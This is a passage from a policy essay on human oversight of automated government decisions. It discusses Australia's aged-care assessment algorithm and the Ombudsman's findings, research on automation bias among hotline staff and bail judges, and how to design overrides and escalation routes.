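Neither rule entitles Ruth to an exception. The official may read about the hospital and still add the penalty, as long as the reasons are relevant and the decision is reasonable.

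### The official who always signs

Suppose the system recommends 1,000 penalties a month, and officials have signed every one for a year. If staff treat the recommendations as final and nobody reads the carers' explanations, DWP is fettering its discretion. It may also be letting whoever chose the system's criteria, perhaps an analyst at a software company, decide who pays, although the statute gave that choice to DWP.

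The second argument is less certain because a program isn't another minister. A court might treat the program as DWP's own policy written in code, and ask only whether officials were willing to make exceptions. But if the supplier set the criteria and DWP can't see them, it is hard to call them DWP's policy, and the case looks more like *Lavender*.

Total agreement with the recommendations proves neither fault, as with officials who follow a risk score. How the office works is better evidence. For example, the software may have no way to record "no penalty", or an official may have to write a paragraph to depart from a recommendation but only click once to accept it. If managers check only the departures, staff soon learn to accept the recommendations.

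A short record of why a penalty suits the case would help, even if the official agrees with the system. "Recommendation accepted" would not be enough, because it does not show that anyone considered the hospital.

### Where Germany and Spain draw the line

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has a margin of assessment when it must judge whether a legal standard is met and the courts will largely accept its judgement, as they do with many examination marks. A word such as "reasonable" doesn't necessarily create a margin, because German courts usually decide for themselves what such words require.

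This protection wouldn't cover Ruth's benefit, because German social benefits come under a separate code, the tenth book of the Social Code. Section 31a of that book allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case, and it doesn't expressly exclude discretionary decisions. Section 35a also doesn't cover an official who signs whatever the system recommends. That situation falls under section 40, which requires authorities to use discretion for the purpose for which it was given. A court can annul a decision if the official never exercised any discretion.

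Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 defines an automated action as one that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, without the direct involvement of a public employee. The authority must first name the bodies responsible for specifying, programming, maintaining and supervising the system and, where appropriate, for auditing its source code. It must also name the body that answers for the decision if someone challenges it. The article does not exclude discretionary decisions, but Catalonia's own law limits automation to decisions that a program can make using objective criteria. The legal scholar Juli Ponce Solé argues for a "reserve of humanity" that would keep discretionary decisions with people throughout Spain.

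The German rule is easier to apply and harder to evade, though it treats a small penalty the same way as the closure of a business. The Spanish rule lets an authority automate minor choices, and an affected person at least knows whom to sue. But naming a responsible body doesn't ensure that anyone considers the person's circumstances. Article 22 of the GDPR also applies in both countries.

### Australia's aged-care tool

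A legislature can also avoid the problem by removing the choice. In November 2025 Australia did this for Support at Home, which pays for care in older people's homes at several funding levels. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then determines the funding level, and another determines the person's priority for receiving it. An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision.

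According to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the first algorithm takes into account what a person can do, how far other help already meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make one case more complex than another. The Aged Care Act 2024 requires delegates to classify people under criteria set out in rules. The department says section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 defines those criteria so tightly that a delegate can't approve a different level of ongoing home support.

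Joan, an invented 84-year-old, lives alone and becomes confused at night. The tool puts her at level 3, but her assessor thinks she needs level 4. If the assessor entered an answer wrongly, the delegate can request a correction within 42 days. If the answers are right and only the result seems wrong, neither of them can change it. The rule against fettering probably can't help Joan, since the delegate has no discretion over her level.

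Delegates can still depart from the tool's result to approve short-term support, end-of-life care or residential care. They could therefore approve Joan for a nursing home against the tool's result, but not for the extra help that might keep her out of one.

Assessors had expected to keep more control. The department's May 2025 guide told them they could accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. Yet officials told a Senate hearing that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the result betrayed what the group had intended to build.

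The evidence behind the change was also limited. The department had collected 22,002 assessments in a 2023 trial, and the consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data. In its report, among the papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, Taylor Fry called it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Its review did not cover whether the system was good enough to replace a human decision-maker. Fewer than 3% of participants (fewer than about 660 people) had completed each of the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for them.

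The department points to its 22,000 trials, while Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, reports that a Senate hearing learned the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. These accounts are easier to reconcile given that the 2023 trial tested the questions and supplied data for building the algorithm, but couldn't show how well the finished algorithm would work without an override.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the reply

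The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. It found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change results they considered clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how their answers produced a result. The department had also not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The first was to explain automated decisions in plain language, let people seek a review, and publish the underlying rules and algorithms. The second was to assign a body to check such decisions.

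The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because the method is fairly simple but, as the official acknowledged in the same email, the Rules did not include the equations for the compounding factors. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

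The Ombudsman's finding is about fair administration. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, so the finding doesn't show that the algorithm does worse than the assessors it overrides.

The main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. It defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

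The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of that year.

In its interim report in November, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The committee found that faulty scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals or residential homes too early. The opposition had already introduced a bill in June to restore the override (HelloCare, 2026, *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule*).

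Until the law changes, Joan can ask the department in writing, within 28 days, to reconsider her classification. By early June 2026 people had made 989 such requests, and the department had finalised 606. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers changed or set aside 132 decisions and affirmed 92, and that most of the other finalised requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of those 224 decisions. This rate is high, but people with strong cases are more likely to ask, and some changes may have corrected an assessor's answers rather than a fault in the algorithm.

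Few people request a review. The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, told Aged Care Insite that assessors had completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, or roughly 250 for every review request. A review that depends on frail people writing letters can't replace an assessor who already knows the result looks wrong.

### Disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) is moving in a similar direction. It funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and officials have traditionally decided which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for each person. This is an evaluative judgement, in which the official has to weigh matters such as whether a support will work and whether it is good value, rather than choose freely between outcomes. Under amendments passed in 2024, a person's budget is instead to be worked out from an assessment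 of their needs, using a method that the minister sets in a legislative instrument.

A further bill reached the Senate in August 2026. It largely kept cuts from the May budget, which forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). The bill looked likely to pass that week with the opposition's support. Critics argued that the cuts would do harm and doubted that the states would have alternative services ready in time. Others object to how plans are made. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after the needs assessment, which many people fear will amount to "robo-planning".

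As in aged care, a person would still assess the need, and a formula would convert it into money. How much judgement remains depends on whether the official who approves the budget can depart from the formula. Suppose two people receive the same score, but one lives with a parent who provides most of their care and is about to have surgery. If the assessment has no place for that fact and the official can't adjust the budget, both get the same amount. Guaranteeing only another assessment with the same questions would not help, because the second assessor would have nowhere to record the surgery either.

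### The case for limiting overrides

Ministers have serious arguments for keeping officials from changing results. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth* (2026), Rae said the old assessment system was slow, inaccurate and very unfair. People with the same needs should receive the same support, whichever assessor visits them.

Human decisions can vary widely. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Aged-care assessors may vary much less, but an unlimited power to override the recommendation would restore some of that variation. It would also favour people with articulate relatives, and perhaps those who remind assessors of their own parents.

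Cost is another concern. If assessors move 5,000 people up a level at an extra $8,000 a year each, that costs $40 million, which could have paid for 2,000 people on the waiting list at $20,000 each. The assessor meets Joan but not the people who will wait longer, and so has little incentive to economise. In HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026), Rae pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds from earlier over-allocation that could go to people in greater need, though some of that money may have been unspent for other reasons, such as a shortage of care workers.

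The argument from speed is weaker. Rae said that waits for an assessment had fallen from up to ten months to less than one month. This compares the worst waits under the old system with typical ones under the new. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office, gives the average wait as 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the override disappeared. The government had also reorganised the whole assessment system, so the figures don't show that removing the override saved any time.

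Consistency is also a limited defence of the tool, because the algorithm treats identical answers identically but assessors still choose the answers. An assessor who thinks Joan needs more help can describe her confusion as more severe, and no record will show that this was an override. Experts writing in Aged Care Insite add that the tool combines 11 clinical instruments, each with its own error rate, and that these errors compound. If an assessment used four instruments, each independently right 95% of the time, all four would be right in about 81% of cases. Not every such error would change the funding level, and many assessments use fewer instruments.

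A fixed formula also does not protect every group from unfair treatment, because it can apply the same weights to everyone and still fit some people badly. In an answer prepared for staff, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing stated that assessors could not override results for First Nations people but should consider culturally appropriate instruments within the tool. In the first half of the 2023 trial, assessors had rarely used the cognitive test designed for Indigenous Australians.

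### A narrow exception with recorded reasons

Australian law has an older way of reconciling consistency with individual judgement. In *Re Drake (No 2)* (1979), a deportation case, Justice Brennan warned that inconsistency "brings the process of deciding into disrepute". He concluded that the tribunal should normally follow a minister's lawful policy but could depart from it for cogent reasons. An agency could treat an algorithm's result the same way.

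Whether the power to depart from a recommendation improves decisions depends on how often the departures are right. In an invented example, a tool recommends the wrong funding level for 80 of 1,000 people. Under a narrow rule, the assessor may depart from the recommendation only if they identify a fact that the tool left out or weighted badly, and a second clinician agrees.

| Rule | Results changed | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong results left |
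|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Any assessor may override | 150 | 60 | 90 | 110 |
| Narrow override | 40 | 32 | 8 | 56 |

The open rule corrects more of the tool's errors but introduces even more new ones, as the ministers fear. The narrow rule leaves 48 of the original errors in place but still produces the fewest wrong results. An agency would have to measure these rates for its own staff, and the evidence from other systems, covered in the next section, gives reason for caution.

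Recorded reasons can also help the department correct the tool. A single override doesn't repair the software that made the mistake, as Yesil objects, but if 30 assessors record that the tool underestimated night-time confusion in people who live alone, the department knows what to investigate. Correcting the algorithm would then help people whose assessors never questioned the result. The department can also compare overrides by region, ethnicity and assessor, which would expose some favouritism, though officials can write respectable reasons for prejudiced decisions.

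The exception can be worded too broadly or too narrowly. The Ombudsman's proposal to allow a different decision in the older person's "best interests" may be too broad, because more funding is in almost everyone's interests. "Clinically inappropriate" is easier to apply and to check. The government's phrase, "exceptional circumstances", could be too narrow, because Joan's case would not be exceptional if the algorithm underestimates the needs of most people with early dementia who live alone.

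In *R (Rogers) v Swindon NHS Primary Care Trust* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held a policy with such a test irrational. A health authority had refused to fund the drug Herceptin for early breast cancer except in exceptional circumstances, and said that cost was not a factor. The court found the policy irrational because there was no sensible way to choose between patients whose doctors had all prescribed the drug. The authority would have had a stronger defence if it had openly relied on its limited budget. The Australian government does say that money is limited, so it could defend a strict test, but it would still need to tell assessors what kinds of case qualify.

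If Joan has to apply for the exception herself, it will probably miss most of the people who never ask for a review now. Her assessor should be able to start the process on the day the result appears, with the disputed fact already on the file. The department should give her level 3 support while a second clinician considers level 4.

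## How well officials catch a system's mistakes

Every rule for referring or overriding a recommendation assumes that the official will do better than the system on those cases. Sargeant and colleagues consider this assumption often unwarranted when a system withholds its uncertain predictions. The one-in-five error rate for the reviewer in earlier examples was invented.

Officials can rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, as when an official suspends Ruth's allowance on a mistaken recommendation, and errors of omission, as when an official overlooks a debt because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a system's advice even when it is good, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

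The number of overrides is a poor measure of how well officials catch a system's mistakes. If a system is wrong about 100 people in 1,000 and officials override it 100 times, they may have corrected every mistake or none.

The type of task also matters. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis, where a right answer already exists and a person could find it. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied predictions of what people will do. Whether DWP overpaid Ruth is a question of the first kind, because a receipt can settle it. Whether a defendant will miss a court date next month is a prediction, and nobody can check the answer in advance.

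### Advice that fits what people already think

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for both automation bias and prejudice in three Dutch experiments. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, alongside evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, so there was no sign of a special trust in machines. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

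The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants did not show it, but they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They may therefore have been unusually alert to the risk of discrimination.

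The experiments compared trust in algorithms with trust in experts, so participants could have relied too much on both. The teachers were also hypothetical, and participants had no other cases waiting and no supervisor to answer to.

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment in which police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their intuitive judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers who behave this way will reject some bad advice, but they will also reject good advice that could correct their prejudices.

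### When a hotline showed the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study real decisions. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. If a child's estimated risk of being taken from home scored 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

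For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts used to calculate the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores, so they could compare families who had the same displayed score but different correct scores. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

| On the screen | Correct result | Share investigated |
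|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All cases with this label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | No label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Same or lower score | About 30% |

If staff had relied only on the score on the screen, the last two rows would be the same. Staff must have learned about the risk from the call or the family's records. Their suspicions were often justified. Social workers took on more than half of the investigated families whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of the other families with scores in that range.

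Staff were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families wrongly labeled "mandatory". Staff investigated about 45% of all reports, so not all of these investigations were errors. But in a follow-up study with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight automation bias when declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval.

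Both studies used the tool's correctly calculated score as the benchmark, but that score may itself have been wrong about a child. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones. The fault was relatively easy to catch, because staff could open the records that the software had counted as zero. They would have been less likely to notice a model giving too much weight to a fact they could see was true.

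Experience may affect how staff use a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than did senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This doesn't show which group was right more often. But if the senior workers' independence helps them catch mistakes, an agency could catch fewer as they retire.

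### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

The least encouraging evidence about overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

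A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both assess defendants equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released miss court or are arrested. If only 10 of the 80 defendants the algorithm scored as lowest risk would have done so, the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

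Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar groups of defendants. The researchers used the cases of judges who released nearly everyone to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at their existing release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

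The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants, but differed in their use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

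These judges had little chance to gather more information than the algorithm used. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The law also gave them a single aim, to release most people while limiting misconduct, so the result may not apply where officials must weigh several aims. The result also depends heavily on the estimates for detained defendants. Under the most extreme assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

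The findings from the hotline and the bail court therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Hotline staff had heard the caller and could check the family's records, while the judges had mostly read a form. Officials seem more likely to catch a mistake when they can see evidence that contradicts it. For example, an official who has Ruth's receipts is better placed to catch a mistake than one who has only her score and a sense that something is wrong.

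Overrides do not reliably help disadvantaged groups either. In Allegheny County, the staff's decisions had substantially smaller racial and economic disparities than following the tool alone would have produced, although introducing the tool did not change the existing disparities. Fogliato and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 study of bail by the economist Alex Albright, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

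### Scores that hardly change anything

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is a field study that shows officials discussing scores as they decide. It analyses recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score after they had discussed a report and reached a first view. The transcripts cover 207 reports, only some of which had scores.

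The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the team's decision. In both, the team had planned to take no action but decided to have the allegations investigated after seeing a high score. Across the scored reports, the researchers found no significant link between the score and the decision.

Staff welcomed scores that agreed with their own view and never questioned them. They ignored scores in the middle of the scale, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away. Some explanations were sound, since the tool used nothing from the current report. Others rested on a misunderstanding of the tool, such as the belief that it counted parents' criminal records.

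The transcripts don't show whether the teams or the scores were right. The teams also knew researchers were recording them, and the county has since updated the tool. Eiermann and colleagues cite a larger trial of the same tool, published in 2025, in which staff who saw scores became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

This evidence raises another concern besides the fear that officials will obey a machine. In most of these meetings, the score would have had little effect on the decision, whether it was right or wrong. An agency may believe that it has combined human and machine judgement when its staff have made the same decision they would have made without the score.

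A language model can give an official a recommendation with fluent reasons, not just a score. In the research that Sargeant and colleagues review, people accepted a model's output more often when the model explained it, whether or not the output was correct. The Colorado unemployment test measured only the models, so it doesn't show how many of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 94 wrongful denials an official would have caught. To catch one, the official would have had to notice that a fact was missing from an argument that read well.

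### Why officials follow advice they doubt

Checking takes time. Suppose an official has 60 cases in a seven-hour day, and accepting a recommendation takes five minutes but investigating and rejecting one takes 25. The official can then reject only six. If 15 look doubtful, the official must accept the other nine or work late.

Algorithms can also add to the workload. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on a two-year study of a child-welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect and enter information about families for the algorithms. When the tools disrupted the agency's procedures, the caseworkers also had to repair the damage, with no relief from their other duties.

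Officials may also know too little about a system to judge when to distrust it. Saxena and Guha cite research that found staff on the Allegheny hotline received minimal information about the tool and made a game of working out how it behaved. In Douglas County, some workers admitted they had not read the training materials. An official who doesn't know which records a score uses can't tell whether the score already takes a particular fact into account.

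Officials also face more individual blame for a bad outcome if they rejected the system's recommendation, because the file shows that they ignored a warning. If they followed it, others share the responsibility.

Albright's research on a natural experiment in bail decisions supports this explanation. Judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even though the predictions of risk had not. Albright thinks the recommendations may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes.

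Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Some earlier experiments had found that making people accountable reduced automation bias. The results may differ because of what people expect to answer for. A judge who fears being blamed for one notorious release has a reason to detain more people, but not to check each case more carefully.

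Supervisors can reinforce the pressure to follow a system's recommendations. On 5 June 2017, a risk tool used by US immigration officers stopped recommending release. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose release.

### A model in which disagreement is costly

McLaughlin and Spiess model this pressure mathematically. A designer decides when a system will recommend the cautious option, such as suspending a payment. The system and the official each have information the other lacks. The official sees the recommendation, combines it with what they know, and decides. An official who wrongly rejects the recommendation suffers a personal penalty. In the earlier example, this penalty lowered the threshold for suspending a payment from 0.83 to 0.67.

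Suppose the system recommends suspending 100 people, each with a 0.85 probability of overpayment. The official telephones them all, and the probability becomes 1 for 40 of them and 0.75 for the other 60. Without a penalty, the official suspends the 40 and keeps paying the 60, so 45 overpayments continue, for a total harm of 90. With the penalty, 0.75 is above the official's threshold, so the official suspends everyone. Fifteen people wrongly lose their payments, for a total harm of 150.

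The telephone calls revealed useful information, but the official ignored it. If the system had passed on the same 100 alerts without a recommendation, and no penalty had applied, the harm would have been 90. The recommendation is therefore worse than none in this example, and McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that this can happen in their model.

The best recommendation therefore isn't always the decision the system would make by itself. When officials are afraid to reject one kind of recommendation, the designer should have the system give it less often. For example, the system might recommend suspension only above 0.9, even though 0.83 would be the right threshold if it were deciding alone. The proof covers small penalties and requires some assumptions about how the two sets of information relate. A rarer recommendation is also stronger evidence, so officials will have better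 grounds for following it.

A system can also offer a neutral answer, such as "don't know". McLaughlin and Spiess show that a well-designed system with this option can do at least as well as the official or the machine alone, whichever is better, provided that the neutral answer carries no penalty. When the official sees a probability rather than a recommendation, it is better in their model to withhold the probability if it is near the point where the best decision changes. In the decision about Ruth's benefit, that point is 0.83.

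These results come from a model, and McLaughlin and Spiess did not test them on officials. Real officials may read silence as a hint, especially if they learn that the system tends to withhold high scores. Withholding a prediction also removes information that a confident, well-protected official could have used. It would be better to remove the penalty where possible. An agency that requires a supervisor's approval only for rejected recommendations could instead review equal samples of rejected and accepted ones, so that agreeing with the system no longer guarantees that an official avoids review.

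### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring human review then does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, its supplier and the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

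The Allegheny results count against the broadest version of the first claim, since hotline staff corrected many scores that were too low. But the argument about legitimacy requires only that agencies rely on review without finding out whether it works. Legal tests of meaningful human involvement, for instance, cover a reviewer's authority, training and access to the facts, but a reviewer could satisfy all of them and still do no better than chance at choosing which decisions to override.

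Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

This would stop some bad systems, but it doesn't settle what an agency should do if its reviewers perform poorly. Removing them could be worse than keeping them if the system makes errors that only a person with the file could notice. The agency could instead try to improve the review, and there is some evidence on four ways to do so.

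### Recording a judgement first

An official can record a provisional decision before seeing the system's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar methods on online volunteers in *To Trust or to Think*. The methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, although participants disliked the methods that worked best. Fogliato and colleagues describe the wider evidence on asking users to decide first as mixed.

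In Douglas County, teams formed a view before they saw the score and then almost always kept it. The study had no group that saw the score first, so the order may not have been the cause. But an agency that wants officials to learn from a system as well as resist it should not assume that having them form a view first will achieve both.

Even if recording officials' first views doesn't improve their decisions, it lets the agency count how often they change their minds after seeing the recommendation, and in which direction. If they move from "no penalty" to "penalty" in 200 cases and never the other way, the recommendation is clearly influencing them, whatever they say about deciding independently.

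### Seeding known errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Officials may likewise miss a larger share of a system's mistakes when the system is accurate, because an official who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

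Airports deal with this by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. A benefits agency could similarly add files with known mistakes to an official's queue. The evidence for this method comes from image searches, and reading a claimant's file is a different task. The Allegheny fault is closer to that task, since it was in effect an accidental test of whether officials notice wrong scores. An agency should not repeat that test on real families, but it can use closed cases and make sure no decision on them takes effect.

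The test needs enough files to estimate the catch rate precisely. If officials catch 120 of 200 planted errors, their true rate is probably between 53% and 67%, but if one official catches 12 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from just below 40% to about 80%. The agency should also include correct recommendations, because otherwise an official who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

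### Showing which facts are missing

A general explanation of a recommendation doesn't seem to help much. It had no effect on the police officers' trust, and it may persuade people to accept wrong advice. A list of missing facts, by contrast, gives the official something to do, such as asking Ruth whether she pays for care.

The SPEC method produced such lists in the Colorado test, but Afane and colleagues did not measure whether officials make better decisions with its help. Indirect support comes from a study of radiologists, cited by Angelova and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not improve accuracy on average unless the doctors also received contextual information about the case.

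A list of missing facts could itself create automation bias, because an official who sees three listed may stop looking for a fourth. An agency could test this by leaving a known gap off the list in some of its seeded files.

### Measuring reviewers

The variation among the bail judges is the strongest argument for measuring their overrides. Letting every judge override the algorithm would have kept the bad overrides along with the good ones, while a ban would have blocked overrides by the 10% of judges who improved on the algorithm. The survey answers also suggest that training might, for example, teach judges to give more attention to a defendant's finances and less to demographic factors. Angelova and colleagues did not test whether such training works.

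Ranking individual officials is difficult. The judges had decided an average of about 600 cases each, yet the estimates were still generally too imprecise to show how well a particular judge performed. An agency that promotes or disciplines officials based on a few dozen overrides would mostly be responding to luck. It can learn more by examining a whole team's results or by comparing officials who have received different training or information.

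A benefits agency has an advantage over a court because it can often find out what was true in a case. It can draw a random sample of referred cases, including those where the official agreed with the system, and have experienced staff reinvestigate them without seeing the system's recommendation or the official's decision. If it assigns cases to officials at random, differences in the officials' results are less likely to come from differences in the claimants.

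Suppose reviewers in such a sample miss 20% of overpayments and wrongly stop 40% of valid payments. Using the earlier figures, reviewing an alert with a 0.71 probability of being right would have an expected harm of 1.94, against 1.42 for leaving the payment alone. Until the reviewers have better evidence or training, the agency would do less harm by not referring those alerts to them.

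## Where referred cases go, and when to stop a whole system

Even a skilled reviewer can't help Ruth if her file sits in a shared inbox or reaches somebody who has no power to cancel the debt. An agency that refers or escalates cases needs to decide beforehand who will receive them, what those people may do and how long they have.

### What an escalation route has to settle

Suppose the official handling Ruth's case isn't sure whether DWP should average her earnings and wants a specialist to decide. The referral route needs six parts.

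| Part | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Averaging could bring her earnings below the limit. |
| Recipient | A named team that specialises in the earnings rules |
| Authority and information | The specialist can cancel the alleged overpayment, and sees the payslips, the receipts, Ruth's letter and the official's question. |
| Deadline | Ten working days from the day the official sends the file |
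| Ruth's position meanwhile | DWP keeps paying her and does not recover anything or add a penalty. |
| Record | The question, the answer, the reasons and the dates |

The trigger should be something the official can recognise in the file. If the instruction is to escalate "complex" cases, officials with long queues will classify few cases as complex. A specific test, such as whether an average falls below £196, takes a minute to check.

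The person who receives a referred case must know something the official doesn't, or be able to do something the official can't. Otherwise the referral only adds a wait. The review route that Australia plans for aged-care assessments, for instance, will help Joan only if the reviewer can change her funding level.

In 2023, Amsterdam tested Smart Check, an algorithm to choose which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the decision, so the investigator didn't rule on their own findings. The entry sets no deadline for any step, although payments could be late during an investigation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare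 AI* (2025). A city official's figures showed that more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

### Whether Ruth is paid while she waits

At a 0.71 probability of overpayment, continuing Ruth's allowance is expected to do less harm than suspending it, so DWP should pay her until the specialist decides. It should not collect the £166.60 either, because she would be repaying a debt that nobody has confirmed.

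If Ruth's earnings really are too high, continuing to pay her adds £83.30 a week to her debt. If the specialist takes five weeks instead of two, she owes another £249.90. DWP could promise not to recover money that it pays after missing its own deadline. It would then bear the cost of being late and have a reason to be on time. The promise should exclude people who hold back documents DWP has asked for, since they could otherwise profit from the delay. Some carers would rather go without the money than risk a debt, so Ruth should also be able to ask for a pause in payments.

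A new applicant has no payment to continue, so the agency should make a provisional one if the law allows, or set a much shorter deadline. Someone whose payments the agency has already stopped also needs an answer within days.

### When cases arrive faster than reviewers can decide them

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a week and refers 8% of them, or 800, to twelve reviewers. Each reviewer decides 60 cases a week, for a total of 720. The backlog therefore grows by 80 cases a week and reaches 2,080 after 26 weeks, when a newly referred case waits almost three weeks. If the agency has promised to decide within ten working days, it starts to break that promise in about the eighteenth week, when the backlog passes 1,440 cases, or two weeks of work.

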